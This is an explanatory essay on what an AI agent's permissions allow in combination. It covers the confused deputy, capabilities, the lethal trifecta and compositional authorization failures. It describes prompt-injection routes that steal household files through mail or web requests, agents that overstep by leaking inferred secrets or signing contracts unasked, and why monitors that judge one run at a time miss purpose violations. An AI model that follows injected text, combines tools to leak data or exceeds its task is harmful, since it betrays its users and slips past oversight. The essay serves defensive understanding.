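# Explaining to non-experts what an AI agent's permissions allow in combination

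## What users approve when they give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail account, a web browser or a payment service. A chatbot without tools can only write replies, but the same model with tools can find an electrician's invoice in an inbox, check it against a contract and write to the electrician about the difference. Because the agent works inside a person's accounts, that person has to give it access. Companies often ask for consent to one ability at a time, with reading mail on one screen and sending it on another. The agent can then combine these abilities to do things that no screen mentioned. Some security researchers try to work out in advance what a set of permissions makes possible. Others study how to explain this to the people who grant the permissions, most of whom have never had a reason to learn how agents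 work, and whether the explanation changes their decisions.

### Tools and the protocol that connects them

A tool is a function that a language model can run. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, a plain-language guide from a campaign group, uses the example of a calendar with tools such as "retrieve events", "create event" and "edit event". Each tool has a name, usually a description, and a list of the inputs it needs. The app gives the model these details along with the user's request. If the model chooses a tool, it writes a call, such as "create event" with a title and a date. The app passes the call to the calendar service, which carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. The model then either makes another call or stops. This means the model chooses which tools to use for the user's request, and in what order.

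A common way to connect a language model to outside services is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program on the service's side, called a server, lists the tools and carries out the calls. The app in which the user talks to the model is called the host, and one host can connect to many servers. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and run them without the user naming them. Users seldom see the protocol's name because products call these links "connectors" or "connected apps".

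The protocol has spread quickly. In July, a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, though downloads measure developer activity rather than the number of users. In November, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced that MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other services were generally available, with user confirmations built in. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to access those services through Google's own servers, as Smith reported in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026).

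After a user connects an app to a server, the server may add or withdraw tools and notify the app of the change. Google presents this as a convenience, since agents that check the list of tools again get improvements automatically. It also means that a user who reviewed a connector's tools may have a different set a few months later.

The results come back as text, so whoever wrote that text can try to steer the agent. Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent treats as an instruction. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained in a March post that language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent that follows such text is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that another party leads into misusing its own authority.

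### Grant time and action time

Users give consent at grant time, when they connect a tool or set a permission, and later at action time, when the agent requests approval for a particular action.

Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, describes approval at both grant time and action time in its instructions for connectors. At grant time, the user picks a service from a directory and presses a button to connect it. On the service's own page, the user then signs in, reviews the access Claude requests, and approves it. At action time, later and during a conversation, Claude may stop and ask for approval before it uses one of the connector's tools. The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow". If the user chooses "Always allow", Claude no longer asks before using that tool, so a click at action time creates a new grant.

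The screen where a user grants access often relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one company's software access to an account with another company without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into units called scopes. Google defines a scope as a string of text that contains the app's name, the kind of data and the level of access, and it gives each scope a short description. Descriptions of Gmail scopes include "View your email messages and settings" and "Send email on your behalf". A broader scope covers reading, composing and sending together, and a narrower one covers labels and headers but not the body of a message. The developer decides which scopes to request, though Google advises requesting as few as possible, and the user chooses from those. Gmail has no scope for sharing only the messages from a child's school, for example.

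A scope sets the most an agent can do, but the agent may be able to do less, depending on which tools the server offers and whether the app asks the user first. When Google's public Gmail server opened in November, Smith found that it could create drafts but not send them, while Anthropic's own Gmail connector could send, reply and forward. Two agents could therefore have the same scope, granted by the same user in the same words, and only one of them be able to send email.

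A permission and the safeguard on its use can also be explained in different places. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Google's sign-in screen mentions permission to send email, while Claude's default is to ask before sending each message, though some settings relax this. A user reading Google's screen therefore sees that Claude can send email, but the promise to ask first is on a separate page from Anthropic.

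People also don't reliably decide what an agent may do when they grant it access, even if they have the chance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants who could set rules for an agent in advance mostly chose to have it ask them when it was about to act. They then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action, and Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that it shows only the next step.

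A permission is a single recorded grant that lets an agent use one tool or resource in a stated way, such as an approved OAuth scope or an "Always allow" for one tool. Combined reach is everything an agent could bring about by using all its permissions together, including through other programs and people who respond to it. For example, if an agent writes to a plumber and the plumber turns up, the visit is part of the agent's combined reach, even though none of its permissions mentions plumbers. Combined reach includes outcomes nobody expects, because prompt injection can push an agent well outside its ordinary use.

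The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accept that risk can't be judged one tool at a time. They noted in a March post that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. The consent principles on the front page of the MCP specification say that users "should understand what each tool does before authorizing its use", but none of them covers what several tools can do together. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the app.

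### A household assistant with four permissions

Suppose a user with no technical training signs up for a household assistant to help with the paperwork of a family home. Over a few weeks, the user grants it four permissions, each for a sensible reason.

| Order | What the user wants done | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read mail | Keep track of bills and school letters | "Household Assistant wants to: View your email messages and settings. Allow?" |
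| 2. Read files | Find the insurance policy and the boiler warranty | "Household Assistant wants to: See the files in your online storage. Allow?" |
| 3. Send mail | Answer the school, book repairs | "Household Assistant wants to: Send email on your behalf. Allow?" |
| 4. Browse the web | Compare energy prices, look up opening hours | "Household Assistant wants to: Browse the web for you. Allow?" |

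The two mail descriptions are Google's own, and the rest of the wording is illustrative. Real products often separate permissions less clearly than this example does. If a developer requests Gmail's broader scope, reading and sending appear on one line, so the user approves both with one answer instead of two.

The user grants the first permission with bills in mind, but it lets the agent read every message in the account, however old. A family mailbox also holds test results, quarrels, things other people shared in confidence, and the links and codes that companies send to confirm a sign-in. The prompt does not mention attachments, though an agent may well open them. Anthropic's connector, for example, can read attached files of up to about 12 megabytes. The prompt also does not cover what happens to the copies. Anthropic stores what its connectors retrieve on its own servers until the user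 deletes the chat. The permission has no end date. According to Anthropic, switching a connector off in a Claude conversation stops its use there but leaves Claude signed in to the account until the user disconnects it on a separate page. The user also cannot see from the prompt that anyone who knows the email address can now send text that the agent may read.

The "files" in the next prompt include whatever other people have shared with the owner of the online storage account, though the user probably thinks of documents they made themselves. Anthropic's Drive connector follows the owner's existing access, so it can reach a file that a relative shared years ago, and the relative has no say in it. The connector can read documents, spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and images, which in a household could mean tax returns, a scanned passport or a draft will. Shared files also give outsiders another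 way to interfere. Privacy International mentions attacks in which a file shared through Google Drive could manipulate a chatbot with access to that drive. The household assistant has permission only to read files. Some connectors with the same product name allow more, and Anthropic's can also share, move and trash files.

The sending prompt, the shortest of Google's descriptions, uses the words "on your behalf". This means that mail from the assistant arrives from the user's own address, and the school or the bank will treat it as the user's own. The user cannot tell from the prompt who may receive these messages, what the assistant may put in them, how many it may send, or whether it will show each one first. Google puts viewing messages in its strictest tier of scopes, "restricted", and sending them one tier lower, in "sensitive". The tiers are based on how much of a user's data a developer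 can access. That is a reasonable basis for vetting developers, but it would mislead a user who took it as a ranking of harm, since a single message can cancel a policy or accept a quote.

Browsing sounds like the mildest of the four because, to most people, it means looking at pages. But an agent controlling a browser can also press buttons and submit forms, and on a site where the user has signed in, it does so as the user. Some people may never see a prompt asking them to approve this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent freely used it to do things that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. This was one product in one month, and products change fast.

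Each permission request also appears on its own. When the request to browse appears, the screen doesn't show that the assistant can already read the user's mail and files and send messages. The user granted that access on other days, for other tasks, and is now thinking about energy prices.

### Understanding and approving

A natural remedy is to tell the user what the four permissions allow in combination. This assumes the user doesn't already know, which seems likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that even software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see, and none of the household user's screens shows this combined access.

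It also assumes that a user who knew would decide differently, which does not follow. Someone may understand exactly what an assistant could do and still approve the request because the school wants an answer by Friday and the risk seems remote. Someone else may refuse out of unease, without understanding the request, and lose a useful service without being any safer. Researchers who recorded only clicks could not distinguish a well-informed refusal from a nervous one. Hossain and colleagues therefore scored participants' comprehension separately from their approvals, and counted approvals of both harmless requests and requests that broke the user's rules.

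The two things to find out about the household user are whether they understand what the four permissions allow in combination, and whether understanding this changes what they approve.

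## The confused deputy and the idea of capabilities

Long before language models could call tools, programs misused permissions that people had given them for good reasons. The term "confused deputy" comes from a case involving a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form a computer can run.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and optionally name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.

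Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a right of its own, a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory. That directory also contained (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. The accident then took four steps:

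1. A customer who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. Because of the license, it could.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

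No check failed, because the system checked only the compiler's rights, and the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file. The customer was not allowed to, but the request contained only a file name, with nothing to show who had supplied it.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could reject files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject everything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could reject the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output had been correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. The household user from the previous section is in a similar position, since permission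 to read mail becomes riskier once the user also grants permission to send it.

Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It needed its own right to write the statistics and the customer's right to write the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which right a request relied on. Tymshare added a command to "switch hats", so that the compiler could ask to open a file on the customer's authority alone. A request for the billing file would then fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files had access rules.

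### Access control lists and capabilities

The license took effect without the compiler's code selecting it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, which is authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to go through, so nobody has to show which right they are using.

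Many systems with ambient authority rely on access control lists. Each list is kept with a resource, such as a file, and records who may use it and how. When a program gives a file's name, the system checks the file's list for the program or the account it runs under. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary text, so a program cannot make one by typing out a file name.

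| | Access control lists | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the compiler has | A place on the lists of the files in SYSX | One capability, to the statistics file |
| What the customer supplies | The text "(SYSX)BILL" | A capability to a file the customer can write to |
| What the system does | Finds the compiler on the billing file's list and opens the file | Writes to whichever file the capability refers to |
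| Result | The billing records are gone | The customer has no capability to the billing file, so has nothing to pass on |

Even if Tymshare had been more careful and put the compiler on the access control list for the statistics file and no other, this would have protected the billing records but not the statistics. A customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have been allowed to write there. Hardy warned readers who wanted to do without capabilities to remember this file. Close argues in *ACLs don't* (2009) that access control lists cannot give correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because the information needed is lost as messages pass between them. In Hardy's case, the lost information was that the customer had supplied the file name.

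Nobody can take a capability back from a program that holds it, which seems like a drawback, but an owner can still cut off the program's access. Miller and colleagues describe a way to do this from the 1970s. Instead of giving the program a direct capability to a file, the owner gives it a capability to a go-between that forwards requests to the file. If the owner later turns off the go-between, the program still has its capability but can't use it to reach the file.

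### Permission and authority

A capability makes clear which right a program is using, but a program can also have effects through other programs. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), therefore distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the things it has access to, while authority is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs that respond to it.

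Miller's example has two programs named Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to the computer's password file, while Bob only has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, Bob has the authority to change the password file without the permission to do so, and the file would not appear in a list of Bob's permissions. An agent's combined reach is its authority in this sense.

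Authority is harder to work out than permission because it depends on how programs behave. Suppose someone wants to know whether Bob could ever affect a third program, Carol. Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial, but Miller calls it unsafe because it misses every indirect route. An exact answer is out of reach, since it would mean predicting what all the programs in between will do. What remains is to overestimate. The easy way is to assume that every program will do anything its permissions allow and to follow the connections from Bob. This never misses a route, but it also raises the alarm about many harmless arrangements. A tighter estimate takes account of how some programs are known to behave, such as a go-between that forwards only certain messages. Miller writes the relation as

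EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

where EA is the authority Bob will really have, BA is the estimate that uses known behaviour, and TA is the estimate from the connections alone. Each set contains the one before it, so if Carol is missing from either estimate, Bob cannot affect Carol. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of these bounds, which the thesis had described informally.

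If one of the programs is a language model, the estimate can rely less on known behaviour, because nobody can predict what a model will do with every possible email. It is safest to assume that the model might use any of its tools in any way they allow. The ordinary software around it is still predictable. If a mail server has no tool for sending, the estimate can leave out sending email through it, whatever the model does.

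The gap between permission and authority is easy to find in current products. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and works out which of them three coding agents could bring about under different settings. One agent, OpenCode, has a "Plan" mode that blocks its main agent from ordinary file editing. Plan mode still leaves the agent with a command line, and commands can edit files too. It could therefore reach the same 537 outcomes as the normal "Build" mode, and neither mode needed the user's approval for any of them. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of outcomes falls to 76, so Plan mode protects users much more in Gemini CLI than in OpenCode. The counts measure what the agents can do rather than what they tend to do, but a user who picks a planning mode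 for safety is relying on it to limit what is possible.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Smartphones exposed people who had never heard of access control to the confused deputy problem. Android gave each app its own permissions, which the user approved when installing it, but also let apps send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission carries out a task for an app without it. They called this permission re-delegation. The app without the permission gets its effect, even though Android was supposed to ask the user first and never did.

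The researchers collected 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held a significant permission and had a component that ran in the background and accepted messages from any other app. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps. To check whether the core apps could actually be attacked, they built a tool that traced paths through each app's code from an incoming message to a protected function, then wrote attacks to test those paths. They found 15 working vulnerabilities in 5 core apps, and every attack ran without any visible sign to the user. The 15 are a minimum for the core apps, because the tool probably missed some paths. The researchers did not test the popular apps this way, so the count does not cover them.

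The Settings app was one of the five. When a user pressed its buttons for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking, one part of the app sent a message to another part, which turned the feature on or off. The second part accepted this message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch on location tracking by sending the same message.

Felt and colleagues did not think capabilities would be enough here. A careless developer might write a deputy that used its own capability where it should have used the one from the app making the request. Their alternative was to have Android reduce the deputy's rights automatically. When app R sends a message to app D, D keeps only the permissions that both apps have:

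new permissions of D = permissions of D ∩ permissions of R

If R may not use location, D may not use it either while handling R's message. In tests, this stopped all the attacks they had found. They made an exception for replies, because many apps would otherwise stop working. An app that asks another app a question keeps its full rights when the answer comes back. They acknowledged that a malicious reply could get through this way, but judged that this would be uncommon.

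### An agent that reads a stranger's message

For an AI agent, malicious replies are the main concern. Suppose the household assistant is looking through the inbox for bills and opens an email from a stranger. The email contains an instruction to send the family's insurance policy to an outside address. This text arrives as a reply because the assistant requested it by calling the tool that reads mail.

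If the model follows the line, it fetches the policy using the user's permission to read files and sends it using the user's permission to send mail. The storage service checks whether the assistant may read the file, the mail service checks whether it may send mail, and both checks pass. The stranger, who has no right to read the file or send mail as the user, is in the position of Hardy's customer, and the assistant is in the position of the compiler. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls agents "confused deputies by construction" for this reason. The paper points out that an agent asked only to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting, and it proposes hiding such tools until the task requires them and a trusted source, such as the user's own confirmation, has authorised their use.

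Some of the software used to build agents leaves this gap open unless developers close it themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. (The "capability gates" of the title are lists of the tools an agent can see, and are unrelated to Hardy's capabilities.) All three limited which tools the model could call, but none checked by default whether the agent was authorized to use the particular values in a call, such as the account to pay. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain ran a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. The call was well formed and used a tool on the list. The same call failed when Mellafe Zuvic added a check against a list of approved accounts that the model could not alter.

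### Where the analogy breaks down

Hardy's compiler could be fixed because the customer's file name and the name of the statistics file entered the program by different routes. A programmer could identify which line wrote the debugging output and which wrote the statistics. The program lacked only a way to pass this distinction to the operating system, and both the "switch hats" command and capabilities provided one.

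A language model has no built-in line between instructions and the text it is given to read. It receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text and produces its next words from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C identifies this as the main difference between prompt injection and older attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the text separately from the command, but a model has no separate place for the text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do, since they cannot rule out the confusion.

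This also limits what capabilities can do for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the confused deputy cannot arise in a system built entirely on capabilities, because outside text cannot cause the agent to use authority unrelated to the task. This is true of authority the agent was never given, but not of the capabilities it already has, because the model decides which of them to use after reading the outside text. The agent is then much like the badly written deputy that worried Felt and colleagues.

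Models vary greatly in how often they give in to such text. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, against 19% for the 15 flagship models, and one flagship never attempted it. Better models clearly help, but a model that resisted one set of attacks may still give in to another, whereas a customer cannot hand over a capability they don't have.

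Even a perfect separation of instructions from data might not be enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker can always build a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and that tightening the rules to stop this will also block legitimate flows. For example, an email saying that the plumber's bank details have changed contains no instruction, only a statement that may be true. Hardy's customer also gave no instruction to destroy anything, but supplied a file name where the compiler expected one.

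David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is close to the rule Felt and colleagues proposed for Android, but without the exception for replies. It would stop the stranger from using an email to get the insurance policy. Applied strictly, it would also block the kind of task the user installed the assistant to do, such as adding dates from the school's email to the family calendar, since the school has no right to the calendar.

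### Two proper capabilities, badly combined

An agent can also do harm without anyone confusing it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over the web. Each passes its own security check, but together they let an agent send an internal document to an outside server. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "permission laundering" for a similar pattern, in which the agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends out the summary. Every step is within the agent's permissions, and a model can do this without an attacker if it misjudges what belongs in a reply. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not cover the problem either, because it rates the risk of one tool at a time.

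Narrower capabilities reduce the danger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a capability to a whole email service still grants far too much. Capabilities work best when they cover a single object for a limited time. The household user could give the assistant access to one file, the insurance policy, to check a renewal date, and permission to write to one address, the school's, to answer a question about a trip. The assistant could then not access any other file or write to anyone else, but it could still send the insurance policy to the school.

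## Why approving each step does not limit the whole

A stranger's email could make the household assistant leak the insurance policy only because the assistant had permission both to read files and to send mail. Even a user who considered each permission prompt carefully would have had no obvious reason to refuse either one.

### Private data, untrusted content and an exit

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this danger a name and a simple test. Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three features:

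- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

This kind of theft fails if any of these is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, one that never reads a stranger's text can't receive the stranger's instructions, and one with no way to send data out can't pass it to the stranger.

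One tool can fill more than one of these roles. Reading mail gives the agent private data, but it also lets attackers send the agent instructions. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages, then delete them from the inbox.

Browsing is an entry too, since a web page can contain instructions. It is also an exit, because opening a page sends its address to the website, and the address can include extra text. An attacker who runs a website could get the agent to open an address with the family's policy number at the end, then read the number in the site's records. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible exit, even one that only loads an image.

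By June 2025, researchers had demonstrated such thefts against products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But Willison points out that no vendor can do this when users combine tools from different companies, which the Model Context Protocol encourages them to do. He advises users to avoid having all three features at once.

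Those fixes have not solved the problem. At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The following month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

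### Counting the combinations

Willison's test can be turned into a rough count. Each route for a theft needs one private source, one entry and one exit, so the number of routes is the number of sources times the number of entries times the number of exits. For the household assistant, the count grows like this:

| Permission added | Private sources | Entries | Exits | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
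| Read mail | Mail | Mail | None | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Read files | Mail, files | Mail | None | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Send mail | Mail, files | Mail | Sent mail | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Browse the web | Mail, files | Mail, web | Sent mail, web | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

After the third permission, a malicious email could make the assistant send out either the user's messages or the user's files, so there are two routes for a leak. For the fourth, the user sees only one more prompt, about browsing, but the number of routes rises to eight because the web gives malicious instructions another way in and data another way out.

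Checking the permissions one at a time would not have revealed this, because each of the four lacks at least one of the three features and so gives a count of zero on its own. How much each permission adds also depends on the order in which the user allows them. If the user had allowed browsing before sending mail, browsing would have raised the count from zero to four, and sending mail would have raised it from four to eight. It therefore makes little sense to look for a single dangerous permission.

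Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point that two sets of permissions can each be safe but become unsafe when merged. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs two abilities at once. An agent with only one of them, whichever it is, can't reach the outcome and so passes a safety check, but an agent with both can reach it. As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from public benchmarks included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Those sequences came from ordinary tasks, not attacks, but they show that agents routinely combine abilities in this way.

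An approval prompt on one exit may not be enough. Of the eight routes, four leave by email and four by the web. If the assistant asks before sending each email, the user has a chance to stop the first four, but the web routes involve no email to approve. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, makes the same point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Approval can control the sending, but it does not "prevent disclosure through another permitted path".

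### What the count leaves out

The exact total means little because it depends on how one sorts the tools, but the count does show that routes multiply. Other people can put text into shared files, so files could count as a third entry, making the total 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. If the browser is signed in to the family's bank, the web is also a private source, and the total becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted and tested 12,230 tools from public MCP servers. They confirmed 487 as entries, 406 as private sources and 190 as exits. Multiplying these numbers gives more than 37 million routes, but that count treats every route as equally likely to work, and nobody would install all the tools.

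The researchers then built ten routes from popular tools, hid an instruction in content the agent would read, and tried each route ten times with the app set to run tools automatically. Each route succeeded between zero and eight times. The most successful one fetched a web page, read a file on the computer and sent the file through Gmail. The household assistant could do the same. The route that never worked combined a web page, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model is harder to lead through largely unrelated tools.

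The choice of model made an even bigger difference. When the researchers repeated the route from web page to file to email in several apps, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These models are more than a year old. The attackers also used only three fixed wordings, which probably understates the risk because real attackers can adjust theirs. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study of 12 published defenses in which attackers could keep revising their text. These attackers got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although in the original tests almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them.

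The count also doesn't measure severity. A route that leaks an energy tariff adds one to the total, and so does a route that leaks a scanned passport. OpenAI's guide distinguishes an agent's reach (the data, actions and destinations available to it) from its "blast radius", the harm still possible with security controls in place. The count is a crude measure of reach. If the user limited outgoing mail to the school's address, sent mail would still count as one exit, but a thief could do much less with it.

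Finally, the three features cover only data theft. A stranger's email could instead tell the assistant to cancel the insurance policy, which would harm the family without revealing anything private. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025 and welcomed the broader rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which expands the third feature to include changing something as well as communicating with the outside. Meta advises giving an agent no more than two of the three features in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

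The household assistant has all three, so under Meta's rule it could keep working if the user approved its actions. But Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The rule therefore makes the user's approval more important but doesn't give the user any more information to base it on.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also combine its permissions harmfully when nobody is trying to misuse it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, and a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor. The user's search history includes a question about whether non-compete agreements are valid. Each record is unremarkable on its own, but from all of them the assistant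 concludes that the user may be looking for a new job, and it includes this in the report to the user's manager.

Researchers wrote 1,000 tasks in which no single tool result revealed a secret but several together did. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the secret in 88.6%. Instructions to protect privacy raised a combined score for completion and privacy by only about 3.4 points out of 100.

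The researchers built every task to contain a secret of this kind, so the results measure how often models fail when the danger is present, not how often it comes up in real life. Still, refusing every stranger's email would not have made the user in the expense example any safer, because the harmful conclusion came from the user's own records.

Some of these harms involve no private information. OpenAI describes an agent that processes a company's invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent has permission to pay this vendor, and the price is within its limit, so it may try to renew. But renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A payment limit controls how much the agent can spend, but not what it commits the company to.

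### Local and cumulative violations

Even a user who reads every approval prompt closely can miss a violation if the evidence is in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The case unfolds in three steps:

1. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains a prompt injection.
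2. Following the note, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has approved both the auditor as a recipient and the tool that sends files, and the file name looks ordinary. But if the user approves sending it, the auditor receives the rows that the user said must not leave.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a request to send the file to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the action itself. A prompt that highlights the recipient would help with the local violation but not with the invoice case, where the recipient is correct and the problem is what went into the file.

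The permission laundering that Jiang and colleagues describe can have the same result without an attacker, for instance when an agent emails out a summary that draws on an internal salary spreadsheet. In both cases, the information needed to spot the violation exists. Software can record which data went into a file (its lineage) and use that record to check the file before the agent sends it.

### A violation that no single run contains

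Some violations would be missing even from a complete record of everything the agent did. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. The user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when they are free or busy, but not why. Now compare two runs of the assistant:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | Slots 10 and 11 | Slots 10 and 11 |
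| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In each run, the assistant offers a slot that is free and gives no reason. The user would find nothing to object to in either message alone. But the calendar's free and busy times are the same in both runs, so only the reason could account for the different offers, and the assistant was supposed to keep the reason out of its decision. Someone who received enough of these offers might learn to tell when the user had an interview.

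Pandey and colleagues call this a compositional authorization failure. They define it as a run in which every action passes its own check but the whole breaks the user's overall policy, or a group of such runs that break the policy together. The invoice case fits the single-run part of the definition. The scheduling case needs two runs, because the rule about purpose is a comparison. In simplified notation, for any two runs A and B:

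if request(A) = request(B) and allowed information(A) = allowed information(B), then disclosure(A) = disclosure(B)

Here, the allowed information is the free and busy times, and the disclosure is the slot the assistant offers. From this rule, Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of purpose at all. The argument takes three steps:

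1. A single run has nothing to be compared with except itself, and it always discloses the same thing as itself. So every run, taken alone, obeys the rule.
2. If the monitor raises an alarm about a single run, it is therefore raising an alarm about a run that obeys the rule, which is a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises false alarms must therefore stay silent about every run, including both runs in the scheduling example.

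The proof holds however sophisticated the monitor is, but it relies heavily on the definition. If the assistant in run B chose slot 11 because of the interview, most people would say an alarm about run B was justified, whatever happened in run A.

A second theorem in the paper partly answers this. One assistant might pick between free slots by tossing a coin, while another picks slot 11 whenever there is an interview. Both can send the same message offering slot 11. A monitor that sees only the request, the free and busy times and the message can't tell which assistant sent it, so it must either wrongly flag the first assistant or miss the second. This argument is more persuasive, but it leaves open whether a monitor that could also read the model's written reasoning might find the interview mentioned there.

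### What models and monitors did in practice

To see whether the blind spot affects real monitors, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example one action at a time. Each model judged ten versions of the scenario three times, for a total of 30 trials. Eight models blocked nothing in these trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless version of the task, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. When the assistant instead forwarded information to an outsider, an obvious violation, all nine models blocked it in every trial, so they weren't simply approving everything.

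The researchers then showed the models both runs together. Eight of them now flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17, so most of the models could evidently recognize the problem once they had enough information. A real user would rarely have both runs, because a calendar exists in only one version at a time. Someone would have to run the assistant again with a different reason in the calendar and compare the results.

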